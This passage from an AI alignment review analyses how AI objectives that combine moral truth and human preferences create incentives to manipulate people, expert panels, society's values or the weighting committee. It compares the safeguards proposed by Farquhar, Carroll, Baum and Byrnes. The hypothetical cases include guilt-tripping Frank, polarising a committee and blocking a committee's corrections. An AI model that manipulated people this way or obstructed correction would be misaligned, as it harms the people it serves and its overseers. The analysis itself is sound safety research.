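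In the first case, the standard agent wastes four turns getting an answer it already knows, because only an answer it has heard can change its reward function. In the second, like the agent in *Cake, or death!*, it avoids a question whose answer it can predict. The counterfactual agent doesn't waste turns in the first case or avoid the question in the second.

In this comparison, the mother's answer counts as correct only because the designers' default policy is to visit her. If the default were to visit the father, his answer would count as correct. The experiment therefore shows that the counterfactual method stops an agent from steering what it learns, but not that the agent learns the truth. A designer may be content to let the mother decide on a career, but a moral realist can't let her decide what is right or wrong, because she may be mistaken.

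### When a panel's verdict counts as moral truth

Developers can't compare an AI's moral beliefs with the moral facts, so they may be tempted to define M as whatever people, or a panel of experts, eventually conclude. This reverses the AI's incentives. In the earlier example, a panel that is right 90% of the time has a 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34% chance of choosing peace of mind. The table shows the AI's expected score on M.

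| Role of the panel's verdict | AI leaves the panel alone | AI steers the panel toward peace of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence about moral truth | 4.59 | 3 |
| Definition of M | 5.38 | 10 |

When the verdict defines M, steering the panel almost doubles the AI's score. M is then effectively a preference component, so the AI can use the scoring route again.

The designers could instead use the verdict that the panel would have reached without the AI. Like other counterfactual targets, this leaves out any good argument that only the AI would have found. The AI would also follow any mistaken verdict the panel would have reached.

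The same problem arises at the scale of a whole society. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) examines AI systems that take their ethics from the combined values of society. Designers of such a system must decide whose values count, how to measure them and how to combine them, and each decision creates a way to bias the result. Designers could count only their allies, ask loaded questions, or group people the way politicians gerrymander electoral districts. Once the system is running, outsiders could spread disinformation or force minorities to assimilate. If AI systems themselves have a say, someone could make millions of copies of one that holds convenient values.

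In Baum's most extreme example, someone kills everyone who supports a rival ethical framework. An AI designed to follow the values of everyone currently alive would then adopt the killer's values. Baum mostly discusses human manipulators, but an AI scored by the values of whoever is alive would gain from the same methods. A frozen target would remove this gain because it would still count the victims' values, but it would also exclude everyone born later.

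Baum uses "manipulation" broadly enough to include teaching ethics, which he considers good. He argues that designers therefore need a separate standard for telling good manipulation from bad, and that they can't derive it from society's values, because manipulation changes those values. One option he suggests is an AI that mainly maximises total experienced utility, such as happiness, and follows society's values wherever this doesn't significantly reduce that total.

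This resembles a mixed objective in which M limits the damage from a manipulated P. But Baum notes that someone could also manipulate a standard based on experience, by changing how much sentient beings can feel. If the designers fix the standard in advance, any moral mistake they make stays in the objective, but if they leave the choice to society, people can manipulate the standard like any other value.

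### Gaining by changing the weights

Even if the designers protected both M and P, the AI could still increase U by influencing the weight w. If M yields 10 and P yields 4, persuading people to raise w by 0.2 increases U by 0.2 × (10 − 4) = 1.2. For example, raising w from 0.5 to 0.7 would increase U from 7 to 8.2.

The AI could gain even if its campaign did harm by both standards. Suppose the campaign lowers M to 9 and P to 3. At the new weight of 0.7, U is 6.3 + 0.9 = 7.2, which is still more than 7. With any fixed weight, the campaign would have lowered U by exactly one point. This is the same kind of sacrifice the child makes by asking the mother the question.

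Weights can also change for good reasons. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that how an agent combines moral theories should depend on its situation. For instance, theories that judge acts by their consequences assume that the agent can predict those consequences, but often it can't. Szabo and Modgil show that accounting for context can violate the weak Pareto principle, which holds that if every theory ranks one option above another, the agent should too. They compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that appears in every group reverses in the combined data, and conclude that methods that ignore context are limited. The AI's campaign violates the same principle, but in that case the AI changes the weights for its own benefit.

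An AI that can adapt its plans to the weight has a further incentive, which is to push people away from compromise. Suppose it has three plans:

| Plan | M | P | U at w = 0 | U at w = 0.5 | U at w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Preference | 0 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Compromise | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

At w = 0.5 the AI chooses the compromise and scores 6. It would score 8 if people cared only about preferences and 10 if they cared only about moral truth. Whatever the numbers, each plan's score is a straight line in w, so no plan can score higher at an intermediate weight than at both extremes.

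The AI would gain even if it couldn't control which way people moved. If its arguments made a committee equally likely to settle on a weight of 0 or 1, the expected weight would still be 0.5, but the AI's average score would rise from 6 to 9. The AI therefore has an incentive to polarise the committee even though the process is unriggable, like the coin toss in the chess example.

In a fallback objective, the weight is the AI's credence in moral realism. An AI that treats realism as a question of fact, and reasons correctly, can't expect to move its own credence in a chosen direction. If its designers instead set the credence by polling philosophers, the AI can gain by influencing them.

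### Protecting the weights

Designers could protect the weights in the same ways as preferences, with the same drawbacks. If they freeze w at its starting value, persuading the committee to change it no longer raises the AI's score directly. But if the committee later realises that it gave people's wishes too little weight, the AI will keep using the old value. People's views about the weight could still matter indirectly, since those who think it is wrong might stop cooperating with the AI or try to switch it off.

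A rolling version would accept each change as it came, but an AI with foresight would try to prevent changes, as it would with preferences. Suppose w is 0.5 and the committee is about to raise it to 0.9, which would make the AI switch from the compromise to the moral plan. That switch lowers the score from 6 to 5 under the present weight, so the AI gains by keeping the committee from hearing the arguments for raising it.

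A counterfactual version would use the weight the committee would have chosen if the AI had followed a default policy. The AI then couldn't change the weight in its objective by campaigning or polarising. But if the committee corrected its weight because the AI had truthfully pointed out a mistake, the AI might have to keep using the uncorrected one.

Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so making one uninfluenceable means deciding a great deal in advance. If a committee keeps the power to correct the weights and expects the AI to be scored by its corrections, the AI has a reason to influence the committee.

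## Removing influence on preferences from the whole objective

Present- and counterfactual-preference targets change only P, so an AI can still gain by changing people's preferences if their new behaviour raises M. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a design that covers every component of the objective. The AI ranks its options as if nothing it did could affect people's preferences. For example, it may know that a guilt trip would get Frank to donate his savings. But it evaluates the guilt trip using the preferences Frank would have had without it, so in that evaluation he keeps his money.

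### Delicate state

Farquhar and colleagues divide the state of the world into a robust part, S, and a *delicate* part, Z. State is delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberately acting on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are an example, because it may be unethical to rank them, and designers may not trust themselves to write down a ranking even where one exists. A designer who believes in moral truth may think that some political beliefs are better than others but still doubt that the AI's version of M ranks them correctly.

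Some state is delicate for legal or institutional reasons. Designers could reward a trading system for raising a share price, but the law may treat that as market manipulation. Judges sometimes have to apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences, and a path-specific AI similarly has to disregard effects it can foresee.

Removing the incentive to control Z makes an AI safe only if Z is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at Z are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare a system that is stable but manipulable to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right spots but would stay shut if someone used it as a mallet.

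### Cutting the paths to people's minds

In the causal influence diagram, the AI's action and the robust state S both have arrows into the next step's delicate state Z, which has arrows into the rest of the world and into the score. A *path-specific objective* gives the AI credit only for effects that travel along chosen arrows. Here the designers delete every arrow into Z from the AI's actions and from S, starting at the current step. Deleting only the arrows from the actions wouldn't be enough, because the AI could still change Frank's mind by changing the news he reads.

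Let ā be a default action, Z_ā the values that the delicate state would take after it, and π the policy that the AI expects to follow later. Apart from a constant, the objective for an action a is

U(π, a, Z_ā).

This is the total score if the AI does a while the delicate state develops as it would have after ā.

The proof uses the path rule. Once those arrows are gone, no directed path leads from the AI's action to Z, so the AI has no control incentive over Z. Every equation in the model that takes Z as an input then uses Z_ā instead, which gives the formula. An AI trained on this objective in the real world behaves like an ordinary AI in the cut diagram, so that diagram shows its incentives.

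For a mixed objective, let θ̄ be people's preferences under the default, and let x(a, θ̄) be what would happen if the AI did a and people acted on θ̄. The objective becomes

U = w·M(x(a, θ̄), θ̄) + (1 − w)·P(x(a, θ̄); θ̄).

A present- or counterfactual-preference target uses protected preferences only to score outcomes in P. The path-specific objective also uses them to forecast how people will behave, and wherever M refers to states of mind. Farquhar and colleagues show that current-reward-function optimization and counterfactual reward functions are special cases of their method. They add that the counterfactual version assumes the delicate state can't directly affect the rest of the world, the privacy assumption that fails for people.

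### A person in the way

In the paper's simplest example, an agent earns 10 for reaching an ice cream before it melts and 1 for reaching it afterwards. The ice cream melts if the agent goes the long way. A person is blocking the short way, but the agent can clear it by barging that person into a river. The designers mark the person's position as delicate and hold it fixed in the forecast. Barging then never clears the path in the forecast, so the agent goes the long way.

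| Agent | What it does | Reward | Reward minus 11 for each push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Barges, then takes the short way | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step | Takes the short way only if the person is already in the river | 1.43 | 0.9 |

In this example the designers could add the penalty of 11 to the reward, but the method is meant for cases where nobody knows what penalty to write.

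The last row shows that the agent still responds to changes in delicate state. If a random action puts the person in the river, the agent's next forecast starts with the person there, so the agent takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues consider this responsiveness desirable in many cases. But the agent would gain nothing by pulling the person out, even if it could. An AI that had accidentally turned Frank against charity would have no incentive to undo the change.

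### Frank and the charity again

Frank's donation scores 10 on M and −4 by his present preferences, so at equal weights an AI with a present-preference target gains 3 by manipulating him. A path-specific objective with inaction as the default uses the forecast that he won't donate, whatever the AI says. Manipulation therefore scores 0, the same as doing nothing, at every value of w, and would still score 0 if the donation were worth 1,000. The 30% chance that he would have come to favour donating anyway makes no difference, because the forecast for every action includes it.

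An honest argument also scores 0. It has a 40% chance of convincing the real Frank but no chance of convincing the Frank in the forecast. The AI is allowed to make the argument but gains nothing by convincing him.

Small considerations can therefore determine what the AI does. In a weighted sum, a moral penalty for manipulation reliably protected Frank only if it outweighed the good the donation would do. Here a penalty of one point is enough at any w above zero, because manipulation then scores −w and inaction scores 0. Similarly, an honest answer can score highest when Frank asks a question and wants the truth, because P can include credit for the answer itself, whatever he later decides. The AI can also raise M without changing anyone's mind, for example by finding the charity a cheaper supplier.

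The cut removes the AI's incentive to influence a state of mind only if designers mark that state as delicate. If Alice's peace of mind is marked, her assistant has no incentive to soothe her. But if pain is marked too, a medical AI has no incentive to relieve it, and under a hedonistic M with every feeling marked, no action would affect M. If the designers leave feelings unmarked, the assistant again has an incentive to soothe Alice. They would therefore have to decide which feelings the AI may try to change, and Farquhar and colleagues describe the choice of what to treat as delicate as a complicated ethical decision.

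Designers could extend the method to the evidence and weight routes by marking people's moral opinions and the committee's views about w. The AI would then have no reason to sway the committee or to help a panel of ethicists think more clearly. Designers would also need to mark people's answers, because a leading question can change what someone says without changing what they think.

### The recommender experiment

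Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in a simulation that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built. It has ten types of user and ten types of article. Users are more likely to click on articles on topics they like, and clicking makes them visit more often. They also become more interested in whatever the system shows them. A population of neural networks learns to predict clicks, and every ten steps copies of the best replace the worst. Ordinarily, this process draws in predictable users and makes their tastes even more predictable.

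The researchers marked preferences as delicate but not loyalty, since they saw nothing wrong with winning loyalty through good service. They then chose which networks to copy based on the scores the networks would have earned with protected preferences. One version used the users' initial preferences, another used the preferences they would have had after random recommendations, and a third assumed that each user's favourite topic would become slightly more attractive at every step.

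All three versions slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts on average over 100 runs, though the random default slowed it slightly more. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed about as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer. The method thus blocked one source of reward and left another open, as a designer would want for M.

Removing the incentive to change preferences didn't stop them from drifting, because the environment wasn't stable. Even random recommendations changed them, since users in this simulation always come to like what they see. An accurate recommender changes them faster because it shows each user the same topic more often.

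### Forecasts that are wrong on purpose

A path-specific AI may plan with a forecast that it knows to be false, and the forecast can leave out harms as well as benefits. Suppose a pushy street campaign would collect money from people who already want to give, raising M by 10. It would also irritate them so much that they gave less for years, lowering M by 15. The loss comes through a change in their preferences, so the objective omits it. The AI runs the campaign and lowers M by 5 overall. An ordinary weighted sum would have counted the loss and rejected the campaign.

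Stability is supposed to rule out harm of this kind, but it is hard to establish. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people can think critically while others try to influence them from many directions. A single ordinary behaviour with bad results can show that a system is unstable, but proving stability remains an open problem. They also describe a plausible failure in which the content that most interests a user would also radicalise him. A recommender could then radicalise him without having any incentive to change his beliefs.

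Experiments also can't measure the objective beyond one time step. Suppose an AI could open a charity shop on Frank's street. The shop would raise money, and walking past it every day would gradually change his views. To score the plan, the designers need to know how much the shop would raise if it existed but Frank's views developed as if it didn't. They can observe the street with or without the shop, but no experiment can produce a street where the shop serves customers without influencing Frank's views. A simulation can do this. With real people, designers need assumptions about the causal mechanisms and some way to observe preferences.

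### Making preferences develop as they would have anyway

A path-specific objective changes what an AI gains from influence but doesn't limit how much influence it has. Carroll and colleagues examine a stricter design, *constrained real-time reward*. The AI maximises real-time reward, but may choose only among policies π for which

P(ξ^θ | π) = P(ξ^θ | π_noop).

Here ξ^θ is the whole sequence of a person's evaluative states, and π_noop is the policy of inaction. Every possible sequence must be exactly as likely as if the AI had done nothing. Real-time scoring then seems safer, because the AI can't move people into states in which they give higher ratings.

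To add moral truth to the objective, designers can maximise w·M + (1 − w)·P under the same constraint. Manipulating Frank would raise the chance that he favours the donation from 30% to 100%, so the constraint rules it out even at w = 1. The constraint also rules out the honest argument, and the street campaign, because side effects on preferences count.

The constraint also rules out nearly everything else the AI could do. Carroll and colleagues list optimal policies for five small examples, and in all five the constrained AI does the same as the default. Outside such examples, nearly anything useful changes somebody's preferences slightly. If Alice's assistant delivers her groceries and she discovers that she likes fennel, the assistant has broken the constraint. Adding M doesn't help, because a larger moral reward doesn't enlarge the set of permitted policies.

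The formula also has a gap that M could give the AI a reason to exploit. It fixes how likely each course of preferences is, but not the circumstances in which it occurs. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a famine, unrelated to Frank's views. Without the AI, he would favour the donation 30% of the time, so his support would coincide with a famine 9% of the time. The AI could win him over whenever there was a famine, when his money does the most good, and keep him opposed whenever there wasn't. He would still favour the donation 30% of the time, so this policy would satisfy the formula if the AI also matched the timing of his natural changes. Designers could require preferences and circumstances together to match what would have happened without the AI, but this would also stop the AI from changing circumstances, which it must do to be useful.

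### A veto for every possible self

Carroll and colleagues also propose a rule that permits some influence. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if it does at least as well as inaction by every set of preferences that the person could come to have:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every reachable θ,

where EU_θ is the expected total reward when θ rates every step. Inaction always passes. Their full objective, ParetoUD, selects from the policies that pass one that no other passing policy beats, meaning that none does better by some set of preferences and at least as well by all the rest.

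This rule can recommend changing someone's mind. In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher would all rate staying undecided as the worst result, so the AI may encourage either career. The AI may also make Charlie anxious about dehydration, because all his possible selves rate the result at least as highly as inaction.

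In most cases, though, some possible self objects. Natural Bob vetoes the conspiracy content, and the Derek who hates poetry vetoes the push to become a poet. *Constructive Alignment* argues that, because of such vetoes, the rule would probably often recommend inaction in real situations. The problem gets worse as AI becomes more capable. If an AI could use drugs or extreme propaganda to give someone almost any values, each possible self with those values would have a veto.

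The effect of adding M depends on where designers put it. If M is one more judge with a veto, the opposed Frank still blocks the donation. M can block additional plans, but it can't override an objection, even a small one to a plan with an enormous moral benefit.

Designers could instead put the weighted sum inside each test, so that a plan passes if w·M + (1 − w)·P is at least as high as under inaction for every possible self. Manipulation scores 14w − 4 for the Frank who opposes the donation and 6 + 4w for the Frank who favours it. Both scores are positive above w = 0.29, the same threshold as for a present-preference target. The honest argument also passes at that point, but it succeeds only 40% of the time, so manipulation scores higher by both sets of preferences. The rule would then select manipulation, even though Carroll and colleagues designed it to be cautious.

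### The AI Personal Trainer

A better formula may not solve the problem, because the nudges from Diana's personal trainer are mathematically identical to Bob's conspiracy content. Carroll and colleagues imagine an AI that starts at random in either Bob's case or Diana's. Any general rule based only on formal structure must treat the two alike. If it is right to nudge Diana and wrong to convert Bob, every such rule gives the wrong answer in one of the cases.

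If Bob starts in his natural state and Diana starts tired, the path-specific objective, the constraint and the veto rule all choose inaction in both cases. Carroll and colleagues call leaving Diana alone roughly acceptable, and find the nudge hard to assess because it risks being paternalistic.

One could object that the model is incomplete, and that the ratings should include whatever makes the nudge better than the conspiracy content. Carroll and colleagues accept part of this, but they doubt that designers could collect all the morally relevant information from people through ratings. They also expect that systems could learn very similar numbers for cases that should be treated in opposite ways. Designers can choose a suitable rule by hand for a toy example, but not for a social media platform that influences people's hobbies, travel plans and politics at once.

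A moral-truth component could supply the missing information if exercise scores well on M and believing conspiracy theories scores badly, but not every design can use it. Diana exercises because the nudge changes her state of mind, so a path-specific objective that marks this state as delicate does not count the benefit of exercise. The constraint forbids the nudge whatever its score on M. If each test uses the weighted sum, the nudge can pass, but Diana, when tired, rates it 110 points below being left alone. At equal weights, the nudge would have to add at least 110 points to M each time.

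### Limits in place of bans

*Constructive Alignment* treats AI influence on preferences as natural and unavoidable, so its bounded-influence constraint limits that influence instead of banning it. The constraint measures the gap from the baseline policy π₀ as

Δ(t) = d(E[θ_t | π], E[θ_t | π₀]).

Here d measures distance, δ_max caps the gap at each step, and the budget B caps the total. If preferences are hard to observe, designers could compare the choices people would make in some fixed situation.

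The constraint allows Alice to discover fennel, but an AI with a moral goal has a reason to use all the influence it permits. Frank's expected rating of the donation without the AI is −1. A cap of 2 lets the AI raise this to +1 by increasing the chance that he favours the donation from 30% to 50%.

Brief influence also uses less of the budget than lasting influence. If the steps are months, keeping the average 2 points higher for ten months uses 20 points of budget, while doing so only in the month when Frank decides uses 2. The AI would therefore do best to push him hard just before he signs and let him regret it later. The paper's separate constraint on regret might prevent this, but only if Frank's regret lasts until the end of the period.

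Limits on how much an AI can shift each person's preferences may also fail to protect a society. A shift too small to break any one person's limit could change an election if the AI repeated it across a million voters. The paper notes that the problem is harder because people's preferences develop together, but it gives no formula for a shared limit. It recommends stricter requirements for systems with more influence, so a recipe finder might need none of these measures and a companion chatbot all of them.

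### Whether manipulation has a definition

These designs restrict influence in general, without defining manipulation, so they also affect honest arguments. Byrnes, who studies the safety of hypothetical AI built like the human brain, suspects that no definition of manipulation can be precise and robust enough for AI alignment. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes (2026) starts from how people ordinarily use the idea. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we trace the act back to Bob's will and say that Bob manipulated him. This treats a person's will as uncaused, but every desire has earlier causes, including what other people have said. The better an AI can predict people, the less sense it makes to ask whether their choices are their own.

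Approval also affects the choice of word. People tend to call an influence "counsel" if they like it and "manipulation" if they don't.

Byrnes considers several substitutes for a definition, two of which resemble the designs above. One compares what people want with what they would have wanted if the AI had done nothing, so even telling them plain facts counts as influence. The other is an AI that gives people information but is indifferent to what they end up wanting, much like a path-specific AI. Byrnes thinks this fits our intuitions fairly well but would make the AI a bad teacher. To explain something new and unintuitive, the AI has to aim for the listener to understand it, and changing beliefs also changes desires. Designers could mark only preferences as delicate and let the AI aim at true beliefs, but they would then have to separate the two.

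Mixed objectives raise a further worry. Byrnes imagines an AI that wants to maximise pleasure and to respect social norms. It might gradually shift the norms until they permitted what it wanted, while regarding each step as helpful advice. If M bans manipulation but the AI learns what counts as manipulation from current opinion, the AI can weaken the ban by changing that opinion.

Several readers replied to the post. One pointed out that deception, at least, can be defined without a theory of free will. It occurs when someone spreads falsehoods or half-truths and another person acts on the resulting beliefs in a way that serves the deceiver. This definition would cover lying to Frank about the charity, but not a guilt trip that uses only true statements.

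Another reader argues that a general intelligence must already contain a solution. Such an intelligence solves big problems by assigning smaller ones to parts of itself, and it would stop working if those parts kept overwriting each other's goals. So there may be a natural form of non-manipulation to discover. Byrnes answers that human brains don't consist of separate modules, and that people keep the larger goal in the back of their minds while they work on a smaller one. Even if the reader is right, the argument doesn't show what the solution is.

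A more practical suggestion is to leave borderline cases to the user. The AI would follow an instruction to avoid anything the user would call manipulation, and would report anything doubtful. But a clever AI could lead the user step by step until they no longer call what it is doing manipulation, though they would have been horrified to see the whole path in advance.

One reader describes a proposal from the research group ARC Theory that resembles the veto rule but doesn't require unanimity. Roughly, the AI takes an action only if the person's future selves approve of it overall, including those who would exist if the AI had acted differently. An irresistible advertisement fails this test because most of those selves never saw it and dislike its results. Designers would have to choose how much weight to give each possible future, and the outcome depends on that choice.

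Another reader would allow an AI to influence beliefs only in specified ways. For instance, it could answer someone's question without considering what the person might do with the answer. Frank could then learn what the charity achieves, and the AI wouldn't choose its words to get his savings.

These suggestions would give designers a workable but inexact definition of manipulation. How well it works depends on the rest of the objective. If the AI can gain M by changing people's minds, it has an incentive to search for forms of influence that the definition wrongly permits, and this incentive grows with the moral stakes. A path-specific objective removes that incentive, so a rough ban on manipulation could work better with it than with a weighted sum.

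In the table, the rows for matched preferences and bounded influence assume that P uses real-time scoring. "Nearly closed" means that the AI can choose only the circumstances in which a change occurs.

| Design | Scoring route | Behaviour route | Mental-state route | Evidence route | Weight route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum with only P protected | Closed | Open | Open if M scores states of mind | Open | Open |
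| Path-specific objective | Closed | Closed | Closed for states marked delicate | Closed if opinions and answers are marked | Closed if views about w are marked |
| Preferences must match their natural development | Nearly closed | Nearly closed | Nearly closed | Open to leading questions | Nearly closed if people's views set w |
| Veto for every possible self, and for M | Closed | Open to changes that no self vetoes | Open to changes that no self vetoes | Open | No weight to change |
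| Weighted sum inside each self's test | Closed | Open if M outweighs every objection | Open if M outweighs every objection | Open | Open |
| Bounded influence | Open up to the limit | Open up to the limit | Open, with a limit only if feelings count as preferences | Open to leading questions, and up to the limit for opinions | Open up to the limit if people's views set w |
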